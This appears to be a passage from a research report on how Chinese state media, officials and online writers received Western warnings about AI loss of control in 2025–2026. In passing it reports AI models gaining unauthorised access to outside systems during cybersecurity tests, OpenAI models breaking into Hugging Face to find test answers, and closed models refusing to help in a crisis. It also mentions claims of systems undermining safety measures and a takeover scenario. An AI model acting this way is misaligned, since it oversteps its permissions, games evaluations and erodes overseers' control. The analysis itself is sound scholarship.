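He wrote that these steps, if carried out well, would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). He also accepted that controlling the pace of AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. His plan was therefore to widen the lead first and then seek a joint slowdown with China, on conditions. On 13 September he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

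### The replies of 13 and 14 September

*Global Times* answered the American proposal with a commentary in Chinese on Sunday 13 September. By 17:36 that day, Beijing Daily, the city's newspaper, had reposted it on the Sina portal as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Aiming at China's AI! America's 'tech right' produces a Cold War script"). The commentary said the proposal looked like "anti-involution", a Chinese slogan against ruinous competition, but had many hidden clauses for containing China. The word "hidden" doesn't fit well, because *Global Times* itself counted twelve mentions of China in the American essay.

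The commentary clearly describes Amodei's three measures, then calls his plan, in Reuters' translation, "hypocritical and short-sighted" and says its true agenda is to curb China's AI and uphold American "monopolistic hegemony". But it agrees that rapid progress in AI has brought a real crisis of technology escaping control, and that all humanity shares the problem. Its practical argument is that China supplies too much of the world's AI to exclude, and that trying to exclude it would raise the risk of loss of control.

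A longer *Global Times* report in English, which People's Daily Online reran on Monday, relied on interviews. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, thought Amodei contradicted himself by asking for both China's cooperation and measures to hold it back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Anthropic was trying to protect itself from cheaper Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies have strong incentives to make AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is, because a company that looks like "strategic infrastructure" is worth more. But he also said people should take the long-term risks seriously. *Global Times* also cited American and British sceptics quoted by the BBC, *The Atlantic* and the Associated Press, much as the Zhong Sheng writers had cited American experts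 against tariffs.

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke on Monday 14 September. He did not name Amodei in the remarks Chen Qingrui reported. He called AI important to the wellbeing of all humanity and said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper its governance. Confrontation and vicious competition are about rivalry, but "fear-mongering" is ambiguous, since Guo could have meant fear of AI or fear of China.

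Journalists interpreted the reply differently. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), presented it as an answer to Amodei's call for curbs on China. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) also linked it to chip sales and the meeting between Trump and Xi planned for 24 September. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), instead linked it to Silicon Valley's fears that AI would destroy humanity. Chen Qingrui's headline in *Global Times* used the phrase "fearmongering over China".

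An official outlet published Chen Qingrui's article a minute before midnight on Monday, the day the ministry condemned fear-mongering, but the article treats the dangers of AI as real. It mentions four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. It also discusses American politicians who rejected a slowdown. On Sunday President Trump had blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears and said he wanted America to stay in front. In the article, Xin Qiang of Fudan University replied that Washington was so occupied with containing China that it might neglect safety and long-term risks.

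### What the state security minister feared

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI on 13 September, the day after Amodei's. It appeared in *China Cyberspace*, the magazine that had carried Musk's essay in 2022. The title, in the translation by Cowhig, calls for a "strong security barrier" around AI and for the technology to develop in an orderly way. The financial site JRJ (2026), in *中国国家安全部部长* ("China's minister of state security"), reproduced Chen's list of six risks. In order, they are:

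1. Political security. Hostile forces can use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply, threatening the political system and its ideology.
2. Cyberattacks. New American models, of which Chen names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, make it much easier to find and exploit software flaws.
3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign agencies use AI to collect data, and careless Chinese users enter sensitive material into foreign AI products.
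4. Technological monopoly. Certain countries use export controls and closed systems to hold others back "in the name of national security".
5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility outrun the law.
6. War. AI has gone from a supporting role to a key one, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

The essay does not mention human extinction, as Thorbecke pointed out. None of the six risks is about a system that resists its operators. In almost every case the danger comes from people, usually foreigners, who use AI against China. The fourth risk on the minister's list is close to a policy that Amodei had recommended as protection the day before.

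The timing suggests that Chen's essay was meant to introduce National Cybersecurity Week, not to reply to Amodei on Beijing's behalf. The week opened in Jinan on 14 September and ran until the 20th, as Wei Ping (2026) noted in *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线”* ("The 'smarter' AI gets, the more cybersecurity must be 'online'"), and an essay by a security minister in the internet regulator's magazine is a natural way to introduce it. Chen also cites user numbers from June, and a minister is unlikely to have written and cleared a long policy text overnight. Caixin announced the essay late that Sunday evening as a piece about governance. The essay's omission of extinction is still evidence of the ministry's usual priorities, but not of an attempt to rebut Amodei.

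Other official writers were more willing to discuss loss of control that week. On 15 September, *智启新潮护安澜*, a review of the country's cybersecurity work by *China Cyberspace* itself (China Cyberspace, 2026), said that an out-of-control OpenAI model had caused the Hugging Face break-in. It added that OpenAI had slowed part of its work on Astra after tests suggested that the model might reach the critical threshold. The review treated both events as serious lessons and did not accuse OpenAI of exaggerating. It also made a patriotic point, saying that when Hugging Face asked American closed models for help, safety rules made them refuse, and an open-source model from the Chinese company Zhipu resolved the crisis.

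The next day *Guangming Daily* printed a commentary by Li Zhengwei (2026), *人工智能时代更应绷紧网络安全之弦* ("In the AI age, stay alert to cybersecurity"), which called for great vigilance against "extreme loss-of-control risks". Li was describing AI agents with wide permissions that attackers hijack and use to break into computers, so "loss of control" again means something different from what Amodei's researchers feared.

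Sacha Halter, who presented Chen's essay to French readers, thought the party worried mostly about AI's effect on its hold over politics. Halter (2026), *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, contrasted American executives with Chinese company heads and leaders, who had stayed discreet about AI's runaway development. Halter's view fits Chen's list but understates what Xi Jinping said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July. According to Xinhua, Xi wanted to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and asked for measures against loss of control to keep pace with the technology. In the same speech he opposed countries that put their own security above that of others. Official writers therefore had a reason to take the danger seriously, and an objection to Amodei's terms, two months before he proposed them.

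In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The New York Times, 2026), Lily Kuo gave another reason why extinction may seem remote in Beijing. She wrote that China could respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, blacking out the internet and rounding up whoever was responsible. Such confidence makes more sense for a chatbot in a Chinese data centre than for a model that has already broken into other people's computers.

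### One warning relayed, another attacked

*Global Times* handled both Anthropic warnings, which makes it possible to compare them.

| | Warning relayed on 10 September | Warning attacked on 13 September |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Three Anthropic researchers | Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive |
| Claim | AI out of control could destroy humanity within the decade | Frontier AI needs a slower pace so that people can manage its risks |
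| Mention of China | None in the passage Cowhig translated | Twelve, by Global Times' count |
| Policy demand | None in the passage Cowhig translated | A slowdown that keeps America's lead, with three measures against China |
| Treatment | News item based on Axios | Commentary calling it a Cold War script |

The main possible explanations for why the newspaper treated the two warnings differently are the speaker's position and the terms concerning China. Severity doesn't explain it, since the newspaper relayed the more frightening claim and attacked the milder one. Nor does the bad mood after the American accusations of 8 September, because both items came after them.

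Amodei's position certainly mattered to *Global Times*, whose experts talked at length about his company's interests. A researcher who resigns or criticises an employer is also harder to accuse of chasing profit. But OpenAI is a commercial company too, and the *China Cyberspace* writers reported its slowdown of Astra without suspicion. That slowdown involved no demands on China and no measures against it. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, attacked Anthropic's policy paper of 14 May, objecting to its advice that Washington adopt tougher measures to slow China's AI. Given these cases, the demand to hold China back seems the best explanation for the hostility to Amodei's essay.

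The two September texts alone could not have established this, because they differ in almost every respect. Amodei is senior, has money at stake, mentions China and makes demands, and none of this is true of the researchers in the relayed story. A fairer test would need, for example, a chief executive who asked for a general slowdown without chip controls, or a junior researcher who asked for chip controls. The two items also belong to different genres. News desks summarise foreign stories every day, and a headline about doomsday attracts readers, whereas commentary is meant to take sides. Relaying the story may not even show sympathy for the researchers' view, since a story about American companies losing control of their own products makes America look bad. The comparison also cannot show whether an official ordered either item, or whether readers believed what they read.

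The *Global Times* commentary names Musk and Altman only once, as American AI bosses who had endorsed Amodei's call. The "tech right" in the headline might include them, but the commentary criticizes Amodei and his text. The experts in the longer English report also discuss Amodei, while OpenAI is mentioned as a company preparing to sell shares.

Official outlets had a reason not to criticise Musk, whose views had recently been useful to them. In August *美国筑起AI墙* (2026) ("America builds an AI wall"), from the state broadcaster's CCTV News, had cited him approvingly for saying that a ban on Chinese models would not stop China from leading in AI. They had no such reason to spare Altman. In July Hu Xijin's *美国的科学叛徒们惊叫“狼来了”，煽动白宫封杀中国AI奇兵* (2026) ("America's traitors to science cry wolf") had criticised Altman and Amodei together, accusing Altman of turning a public-interest laboratory into a profit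 machine by a "coup". Chinese commentators could therefore criticise Altman by name, but in September *Global Times* chose not to. The most likely reason is that Amodei had written the essay. The choice also suggests that supporting a slowdown was not enough to make someone a target.

### Did Amodei's terms target China?

*Global Times* was right about the central fact, which is an objection to treating the Chinese reaction as propaganda. Amodei did propose slowing China's progress, in a sentence the paper's reporters could quote, and Reuters confirms that he wanted tighter chip controls and action on distillation. A government would have had reason to reject those terms whether it fully shared his fear of runaway AI or thought the fear absurd.

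Some of the three measures are more hostile than others. Any company guards its weights against thieves, and Chen Yixin wanted better protection for Chinese data for similar reasons. The dispute over distillation is about what companies may do with answers from a competitor's product. A ban on chips is more serious because it denies Chinese companies goods they would otherwise buy and aims to leave them further behind.

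Xiang's charge of contradiction is only partly fair. Amodei wanted the curbs first and negotiations later, and *Global Times* itself reported his reason, which was that China could use an American pause to overtake the United States. He was also addressing an American audience that cared a great deal about the lead. Trump rejected calls for a slowdown even after Amodei had proposed to protect that lead, so a proposal without that protection is unlikely to have done better.

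But the sequence is a bad deal for Beijing. China would lose ground immediately in return for the prospect of talks with a stronger opponent, who might by then see less need for an agreement. The published accounts of the proposal don't explain what would bind the United States to negotiate after the gap had widened. Chinese officials could see this problem even if they believed Amodei was sincere.

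The commentary is weaker on motives than on terms. It said the aim was to shut China out of global AI governance, although it had just reported that he wanted to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. Xiao's suspicion that Anthropic would gain from restrictions on its Chinese competitors is reasonable. The broader charge that such warnings are advertising before a stock market listing fits Altman less well, since he had suspended OpenAI's listing, as Halter reported. A commercial motive would not settle whether the danger was real, and Chen Qingrui's article in the same newspaper assumed that it was.

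Amodei's essay combined a warning about AI with a plan to contain China, which also let official outlets respond to the plan while barely discussing the warning. The 13 September commentary agreed in one sentence that AI is dangerous, then argued near the end that excluding China would increase the danger.

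## Which warnings do official outlets choose to amplify?

In early 2026, months before *Global Times* attacked Amodei's essay, two other official newspapers published the views of Zeng Yi, a scientist who also wanted AI to develop more slowly and had signed the pause letter in 2023. *People's Daily* published his conversation with Peng Fei, one of its commentators, on 9 January, and *China Daily* ran excerpts in English on 12 February. Unlike Amodei, Zeng proposed no measures against China, so his interview is a useful comparison with Amodei's essay.

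### Zeng Yi's case for slowing down

In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng describes artificial general intelligence as a tool with broad uses that approaches or matches human ability. He says superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and be more like a living being than a tool. He expects it to develop its own consciousness. People would probably not understand much of what it thought and did, so they would find it harder to control.

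Zeng is worried because nobody knows what goals such a system would have. It might turn out "super-altruistic" or "super-malevolent". Even without malice, a very capable system whose goals differed slightly from human values could magnify the difference into a catastrophe. He thinks no earlier technology offers a fair comparison.

Zeng is fairly relaxed about present-day problems such as leaked personal data and disinformation, because developers can attack their own model, repair the weaknesses and test it again. But he doubts that today's methods will work on superintelligence, and he expects reinforcement learning from human feedback to fail. In this method, which developers now use to give models human values, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. He gives no separate reason, but one follows from his earlier point, since people can't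 reliably rate behaviour they don't understand. His ideal is a system that develops empathy and moral intuition for itself instead of only obeying rules from outside.

Zeng says one country might be able to build the first superintelligence alone, but making it safe for everyone would take worldwide cooperation. He therefore opposes an arms race and wants an effective international institution to coordinate governance. He says countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. Because a mistake could be irreversible, he thinks it "better to slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety first.

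The claim about consciousness is the weakest part of Zeng's argument, and he doesn't need it. A system that isn't conscious could do just as much damage by skillfully pursuing a slightly wrong goal. He also doesn't say how long the slowdown should last, at what level of ability developers should stop, or who would enforce it. The slowdown seems to apply only to superintelligence, so a Chinese company working on general intelligence could agree with all of it and change very little this year. That makes his proposal much easier for official outlets to print than the six-month halt in the pause letter.

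*China Daily*'s editors kept some distance from the interview. They put it in a section called "From the Press" and told readers that the newspaper did not necessarily share Zeng's views. But they sided with him in their headline, "Better slow than sorry", and the more authoritative *People's Daily* had supplied the interviewer.

### Hinton in Shanghai

Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, went to Shanghai in July 2025 for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. It was apparently his first visit to China, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Concordia AI is a Beijing AI safety organisation whose staff took part in several of the events they describe.

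Just before the conference Hinton joined a dialogue between leading Chinese and Western scientists. Their statement, the "Shanghai Consensus", said there was growing evidence that future AI systems might deceive people and escape their control. It added that some existing systems could already undermine their makers' safety measures and had a tendency to do so. The signatories, who included Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, asked for three things:

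- assurances of safety from the developers of the most advanced AI
- global red lines for the behaviour of AI systems, which others could verify
- investment in research on systems that are safe by design

Hinton also met senior officials, including Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a Politburo member, and Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Chen received him together with Yao, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft. The official summaries of both meetings are bland. Chen said Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety", and his guests agreed that progress needed to go with safety. According to the summary of the meeting with Long, Hinton said that AI "poses multiple safety risks and must remain under human control", and called it a promising area for cooperation between all nations.

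Concordia AI reported that Hinton's public speeches in Shanghai were much more specific and dwelt on dangers such as loss of control. Its staff thought he had probably raised the same dangers in private, but neither official summary names a specific risk, and "multiple safety risks" could also mean deepfakes and leaked data. The officials kept his conclusion that people must stay in control but left out his reasons for thinking they might lose it, though summaries of official meetings tend to be vague whoever the guest is. *China Daily* had softened Musk's remarks at Boao in a similar way ten years earlier.

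The conference itself gave Hinton more prominence. He gave a keynote speech in the main forum and took part in the conference's first plenary session on safety. Premier Li Qiang had opened the main forum, saying among other things that humanity should always control AI. Organisers with that much political backing probably would not have given Hinton those roles if they had wanted to hide his message. A year later, a writer for *Qiushi*'s website printed in full his estimate that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of getting completely out of control.

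### Xi's speech of July 2026

By then Xi Jinping had also spoken about loss of control, when he opened the next conference in person on 17 July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this his first known reference to loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. Her comments appear in *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Xi had mentioned loss of control in January at a closed-door Politburo study session, but as a risk of future technologies in general.

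In *Full text*, Xi (2026) made four recommendations, the second of which was about safety, and he returned to safety just before the end. His request that measures against loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) keep pace with the technology is clearest in Xinhua's Chinese text. In the English version, he asks countries only to "constantly refine" such measures, which makes the link to the pace of the technology less explicit.

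In his speech, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity". Unlike Zeng, he did not suggest slowing down. He said AI should be a trusted tool for humanity, whereas Zeng feared that superintelligence would not be a tool at all. Xi did not mention superintelligence or human survival.

Arcesati was unsure how significant this was. Chinese policymakers have long wanted AI to be "controllable", but they have used the word to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. "Loss of control" is newer and probably refers to systems that misbehave. She saw another clue in Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), since an inherent risk may come from the model's design and not only from how people use it.

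The day before the speech, an essay in the party's top theory journal had taken a broader view of human control. According to Arcesati, it was about preserving human judgment, subjectivity and power in the age of AI. In that sense, people could lose control even to a system that did exactly what they asked, if they let it decide everything for them. This concern is serious, but it differs from Hinton's.

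Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina that the speech marked a real change of emphasis, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in a list. She attributed the change to Chinese models approaching the most advanced American ones, which made their dangers less remote, and to the government's wish to lead global governance, which requires engaging with what other countries fear. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic. Both reasons would lead official outlets to print more warnings, so the amount of coverage can't show which matters more.

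### A commentary on the Hugging Face break-in

A week after the speech, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary by Zhong Yan (钟言) on OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Its title asks who should take the blame for AI that may get out of control. Zhong begins by saying that what people had long feared had finally happened. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, and the models had looked for the test material on Hugging Face's servers. Zhong compares them to exam candidates who climb out of the hall and search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

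Zhong uses Bostrom's best-known thought experiment to explain why this happened without ill will. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would keep taking materials, land and energy until it had covered the Earth with paperclips. Zhong concludes that even if everything people say to an AI is safe, the result may not be, because the system can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a path its designers never imagined. Though Zhong perhaps didn't intend it, this concern also applies to China's own standard for chatbots, under which testers score sampled answers one at a time.

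To show that the danger is real, Zhong cites Hinton's estimate and Musk's view that AI might surpass all human intelligence by 2030 and threaten human existence. But Zhong says people must never refuse to develop or use AI, and should speed up its governance instead. Zhong considers European regulators too strict for innovation. Zhong also says the United States leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety, and cites the break-in as proof.

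### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

Qing Yuan's essay appeared in the print journal *Qiushi* on 16 November. It covers the challenges of governing AI, then the weaknesses of existing institutions, and finally the remedies. The passage on human survival is in the first part, after deepfakes, criminal attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan calls it even more alarming that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and writes that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

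An intelligence explosion usually means a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which do the same in turn, until progress far outpaces people. Qing Yuan's term, 智能爆发, is less definite, and jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst". Qing Yuan doesn't define it or explain why a system's goals would change, but does give part of an argument in an earlier paragraph: advanced AI agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, and existing assessment methods can hardly predict the limits of their abilities. If so, a system could change faster than anyone could test it, and people might discover its new goals only after it had begun to act on them.

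Qing Yuan also gives no evidence for the "signs" of escape. The Hugging Face break-in is the obvious candidate, but the essay doesn't mention it. The scientists in Shanghai had said something similar about existing systems sixteen months earlier, though nothing shows that Qing Yuan drew on their statement.

The second part of the essay blames slow negotiations, overlapping forums and weak enforcement, but it most strongly criticizes "certain countries" (个别国家), clearly meaning the United States. It accuses them of treating AI as a matter of national security, imposing one round of export controls after another and forming small clubs outside the United Nations. Qing Yuan says the resulting distrust has held up work on military AI and joint risk assessment.

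The recommendations are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants:

- research on tools that detect risks, trace software flaws and identify deepfakes, with open sharing of the results
- laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, with red lines that nobody may cross
- computing power and training for developing countries
- long-term talks on autonomous weapons, algorithms and data protection
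- cooperation that begins with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief

Qing Yuan doesn't say what the red lines are. The essay doesn't call for a slowdown, limits on training or new duties for Chinese companies, and it asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment.

A programme that starts with the weather is an obvious mismatch for a threat to human survival. Qing Yuan could reply that governments that don't trust each other will never agree on the hardest questions first. That is reasonable if there is plenty of time, but an intelligence explosion might not leave much, and Qing Yuan gives no timetable for either the diplomacy or the explosion.

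### How much weight does the essay carry?

Sheehan was struck by the strength of the passage on survival, while others may take it for the journal's own view. Comparing Qing Yuan's text with Xi's speech helps to judge between these readings. Like the newspaper editors whom Wang interviewed, Qing Yuan seems to have looked to a leader's speech for wording. The sentence on "inherent and secondary" risks, monitoring, early warning and emergency response repeats Xi's almost word for word. Qing Yuan also borrows Xi's opposition to defining national security too broadly and his reference to the horse.

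Nothing in Xi's speech matches the sentence on human survival. Xi spoke of preventing loss of control, and Qing Yuan added what loss of control might lead to. In July, on the website, Zhong had attributed the claim that AI threatens human existence to Musk. In November the print journal made the claim without attributing it to anyone else, so Sheehan has good reason to notice the language. The remedies come mostly from Xi, which supports the readers who see no change of policy, and the two views are compatible.

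The essay's later appearance on the website is weaker evidence than it looks. On 27 November the web editors split nearly all of it into three articles, on the challenges, the weaknesses of the system and the remedies, and posted them within half a minute of each other. They clearly wanted people to read the essay, but they didn't single out the sentence on survival, which is deep in a long paragraph of the first article. Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming, who planned these articles, had also edited Zhong's commentary in July, so some of the enthusiasm may come from a small group at the website.

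The essay's date has also attracted attention, because Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after it appeared. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's record of the meeting gave little detail, as jacquesthibs noted. The essay may have prepared readers for such an agreement. But *Qiushi* appears twice a month on fixed dates, so an essay on AI governance could easily have come out that week by chance.

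### Reassurance in the same outlets

Official outlets have also carried the views of people who reject or doubt the warnings. Zhong quoted Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks that people who expect AI to take over the world are projecting their own behaviour onto machines, and that those who worry have often not found a workable route to safe AI. Zhong included two sentences on LeCun's view for balance, but sided with Hinton and went on to say that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real risk.

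*Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?* (Walsh, 2025), an article by the computer scientist Toby Walsh in *China Daily*'s global edition, was more balanced. It could give Chinese readers of English reasons both to distrust Altman and to listen to him. Walsh said there was a lot of hype around AI and that Altman had much to gain from talking up his company's technology. But he also pointed out that leaders in other sciences that are changing the world don't warn of threats to human existence.

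Only a month before Zhong's commentary, *Qiushi*'s website had carried Yang Jianlei's dismissal of panic about machines. The Hugging Face break-in and Xi's speech came between the two, and either could explain the website's change of tone. But they don't explain why *Global Times* turned to Western sceptics in September, when it was attacking Amodei's proposal. Editors seem to choose alarm or reassurance to suit the occasion, and to have no settled position on whether AI could destroy humanity.

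### Four possible selection rules

Official outlets might welcome one warning and not another because the speaker has high rank, calls for international cooperation, does not demand that China slow down, or partly blames American rivalry. The table checks the cases so far, including the two from September, for these features.

| Warning | Treatment | High-ranking speaker | Call for cooperation | Demand that China slow down | Blame for the United States |
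|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton's visit, July 2025 | Amplified | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Zeng's interview, early 2026 | Amplified | Yes | Yes | Yes, along with everyone else | No |
| Zhong's commentary, July 2026 | Amplified on the website | No post given | Yes | No | Yes, by name |
| Qing Yuan's essay, November 2026 | Amplified | No post given | Yes | No | Yes, without naming it |
| Anthropic researchers, September 2026 | Reported | No | None in the translated passage | No | No |
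| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Attacked | Yes | Yes, after the lead had widened | Yes, through curbs on China alone | No |

These six cases are well known, and the table leaves out any warnings that official outlets ignored. A rule that fits all six could still fail on a larger sample.

A speaker's rank explains the least about which warnings official outlets amplify. Hinton's Nobel Prize surely helped him meet a member of the Politburo, and the three Anthropic researchers got only a news item. But running one of the world's leading AI companies did not protect Amodei. *Qiushi* printed Qing Yuan's name without listing any post, so the essay's authority comes from the journal rather than the author.

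Official outlets also don't require a warning to blame the United States. Zeng criticised arms races without accusing anyone, and according to the official summary, two veterans of the American technology industry took part in Hinton's meeting with Chen. Zhong and Qing Yuan did blame the United States, but they were writing under their own bylines for the party's theory journal and its website. Official writers seem to add the blame when they discuss the danger themselves, without demanding it from guests.

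All four amplified warnings include a call for cooperation, but this is weak evidence that outlets chose them for that reason, because nearly every official Chinese text on AI governance contains one. Officials can also add the call themselves. Hinton talked at length in Shanghai about AI escaping control, but the summary of his meeting with Long Teng kept only his support for cooperation and a general remark about safety. His support for cooperation may have mattered more to which of his words officials repeated than to why they invited him.

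The rule about slowing down comes closest, but Zeng's interview contradicts it. He said it was better to go slower, and that countries with advanced AI, a group that must include China, had a greater duty to prevent recklessness. His interview fits only a narrower rule, that official outlets avoid amplifying demands that China fall behind. Of the six, only Amodei's plan violates that rule. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, wrote in October that Beijing saw the calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back. Zeng's request is hard to see that way.

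Zeng's nationality may be part of the reason. A Chinese scientist who praises China's Global AI Governance Initiative in *China Daily*, as Zeng did, is unlikely to be seen as serving American containment, whatever he says about the pace of AI development. Shanghai welcomed Hinton, a foreigner, but neither the Shanghai Consensus nor the summaries of his meetings include a request to slow down. None of the six cases shows an official outlet approving of a foreigner who wanted every country, including China, to develop AI more slowly.

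## What do Chinese readers learn of Western warnings outside the official press?

Chinese readers also learn of foreign warnings from commercial tech media, WeChat accounts and online forums, often within a day. Writers there don't have to base every line on a leader's speech, as editors of official newspapers do, but they can lose their accounts over a careless post. They usually report the dangers of AI accurately but leave out much of what the Western authors wrote about China.

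### Chinese discussion of AI before 2025

*Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, 2020), the first large comparison of official and unofficial writing about AI, found little difference between the two. It covered 140,000 articles published on People's Daily Online and WeChat between 2015 and 2018. The researchers combined qualitative reading with topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and compared the numbers of positive and negative words. They had expected WeChat writers to challenge the official account, but companies and government agencies dominated both sets of articles. Most articles in both were about AI's economic potential, with strong praise and little critical debate. No prevalent topic on People's Daily Online concerned social or ethical questions.

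Most writing about AI is business news, however, so a few hundred worried articles would hardly show up among 140,000. For *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021) searched posts up to the end of 2020 for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" to find the worried ones. They left out plain news reports and classified 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu answers by hand. On WeChat, 27.1 percent of the articles stressed risks and 7.1 percent benefits. On Zhihu, the figures were 38.7 and 19.4 percent. The remaining authors weighed both or made no assessment.

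WeChat writers, nearly half of them researchers, frequently cited Bostrom's book on superintelligence, though the principles they cited most often were the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Zhihu users were more likely to mention *The Matrix*. "Concerns for humanity" made up about a tenth of the concerns on each platform. That category included nurses losing the human touch as well as machines overtaking people, so fear of a takeover was rarer still. When WeChat writers discussed biased algorithms, they took most of their examples from abroad, such as Amazon's recruiting software, which favoured men. The only Chinese examples Mao and Shi-Kupfer found were of commercial platforms charging customers different prices.

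Bei Zhang's *Affective counterpublics under constraint* (2025) examined 20,037 Weibo posts on AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutional accounts promoted compliance with the rules, while ordinary users expressed a range of emotions and especially favored satire. The gap is wider than the one between *People's Daily* and WeChat in the 2010s, but the platform, subject and method also changed, so the two results don't show that Chinese opinion became more critical. None of these studies followed a particular Western warning to see what became of it in Chinese.

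### Four Western texts in Chinese

Calvin Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, did this for four texts. Duff is a British diplomat who reads Chinese and did the research during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. All four texts predict superintelligence within a few years:

- "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that the United States should stay dominant through an AI equivalent of the Manhattan Project.
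- "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence.
- "AI 2027", by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which the United States and China race to build it.
- "The Adolescence of Technology", which Amodei published in January 2026, sets out the main risks of powerful AI and possible defences.

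Duff found 61 sources from mainland China that discussed them.

| Text | Chinese sources | Share mentioning US-China competition |
|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | 13 | No separate figure |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | 6 | No separate figure |
| "AI 2027" | More than 20 | 60% |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | More than 20 | 18% |
| All four | 61 | 43% |

Duff thinks the higher numbers for the later texts may reflect growing interest in China in AI that transforms society, partly because of the Chinese company DeepSeek's success in early 2025. But "Superintelligence Strategy" came out only a month before "AI 2027" and got far less coverage, so a text's subject and style must matter too. "Situational Awareness" drew a second wave of articles roughly a year after publication, when its author's hedge fund was making good returns.

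Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Duff estimates that total readership was probably over a million for "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and in the hundreds of thousands for the other two. These estimates are based on page views, so someone who read three summaries of the same essay may be counted three times, but the audience is still large for long essays about the future of AI.

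About 52 of the sources, or 85 percent, were neutral, taking no position on what they reported. A neutral summary shows only that an editor thought the text worth reading, so Duff's description of the general pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement" goes further than that figure supports. Some of the writing was sympathetic, though. AI Era, which has millions of followers on WeChat, summarised Amodei's essay the day after it appeared, called him "gentle and elegant" and compared the powers humanity was about to gain to a sword of Damocles. Duff doesn't say whether the other nine or so sources agreed with the texts or attacked them.

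Forum users were harsher on the AI 2027 scenario than the people who summarized it. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a qualitative study posted online in 2025, covers nine items, most of them from the first few days after the scenario came out. One was a Zhihu thread with more than 36 answers and 155,480 views. One user took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo had made accurate predictions before, but still criticized it. Others called it half science fiction or suspected it was meant to influence American policy. Many objected to its picture of China, and one asked why former OpenAI people hated China when, by this user's figure, 28 percent of the company were Chinese immigrants. These users had evidently read the English original, so they knew of passages that most Chinese summaries left out.

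State-affiliated outlets barely covered these warnings. Duff found only that *The Paper* picked up "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and that a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy". *The Paper*'s article on "AI 2027" was a reprint. AI Era had posted it on WeChat less than a day after the scenario appeared, and Sina Finance ran it before *The Paper* did.

### What the Chinese versions left out

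AI Era's article, whose headline announced that the "doomsday timeline" had arrived, includes a short version of the scenario's timeline. It begins in late 2025 with the world's most expensive AI and ends in December 2027, when a fictional system called Agent-5 is consolidating its power and people have only a few months left to control their future. It omits the entries on China, including those in which the country wakes up to the importance of advanced AI in mid-2026 and steals an American model's weights.

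AI Era's timeline therefore kept the most frightening part of "AI 2027" intact for Chinese readers, that AI might take over, but left out part of the explanation of why people would let that happen. In the original, competition leads both countries to cut corners on safety even after seeing signs that their systems are pursuing the wrong goals.

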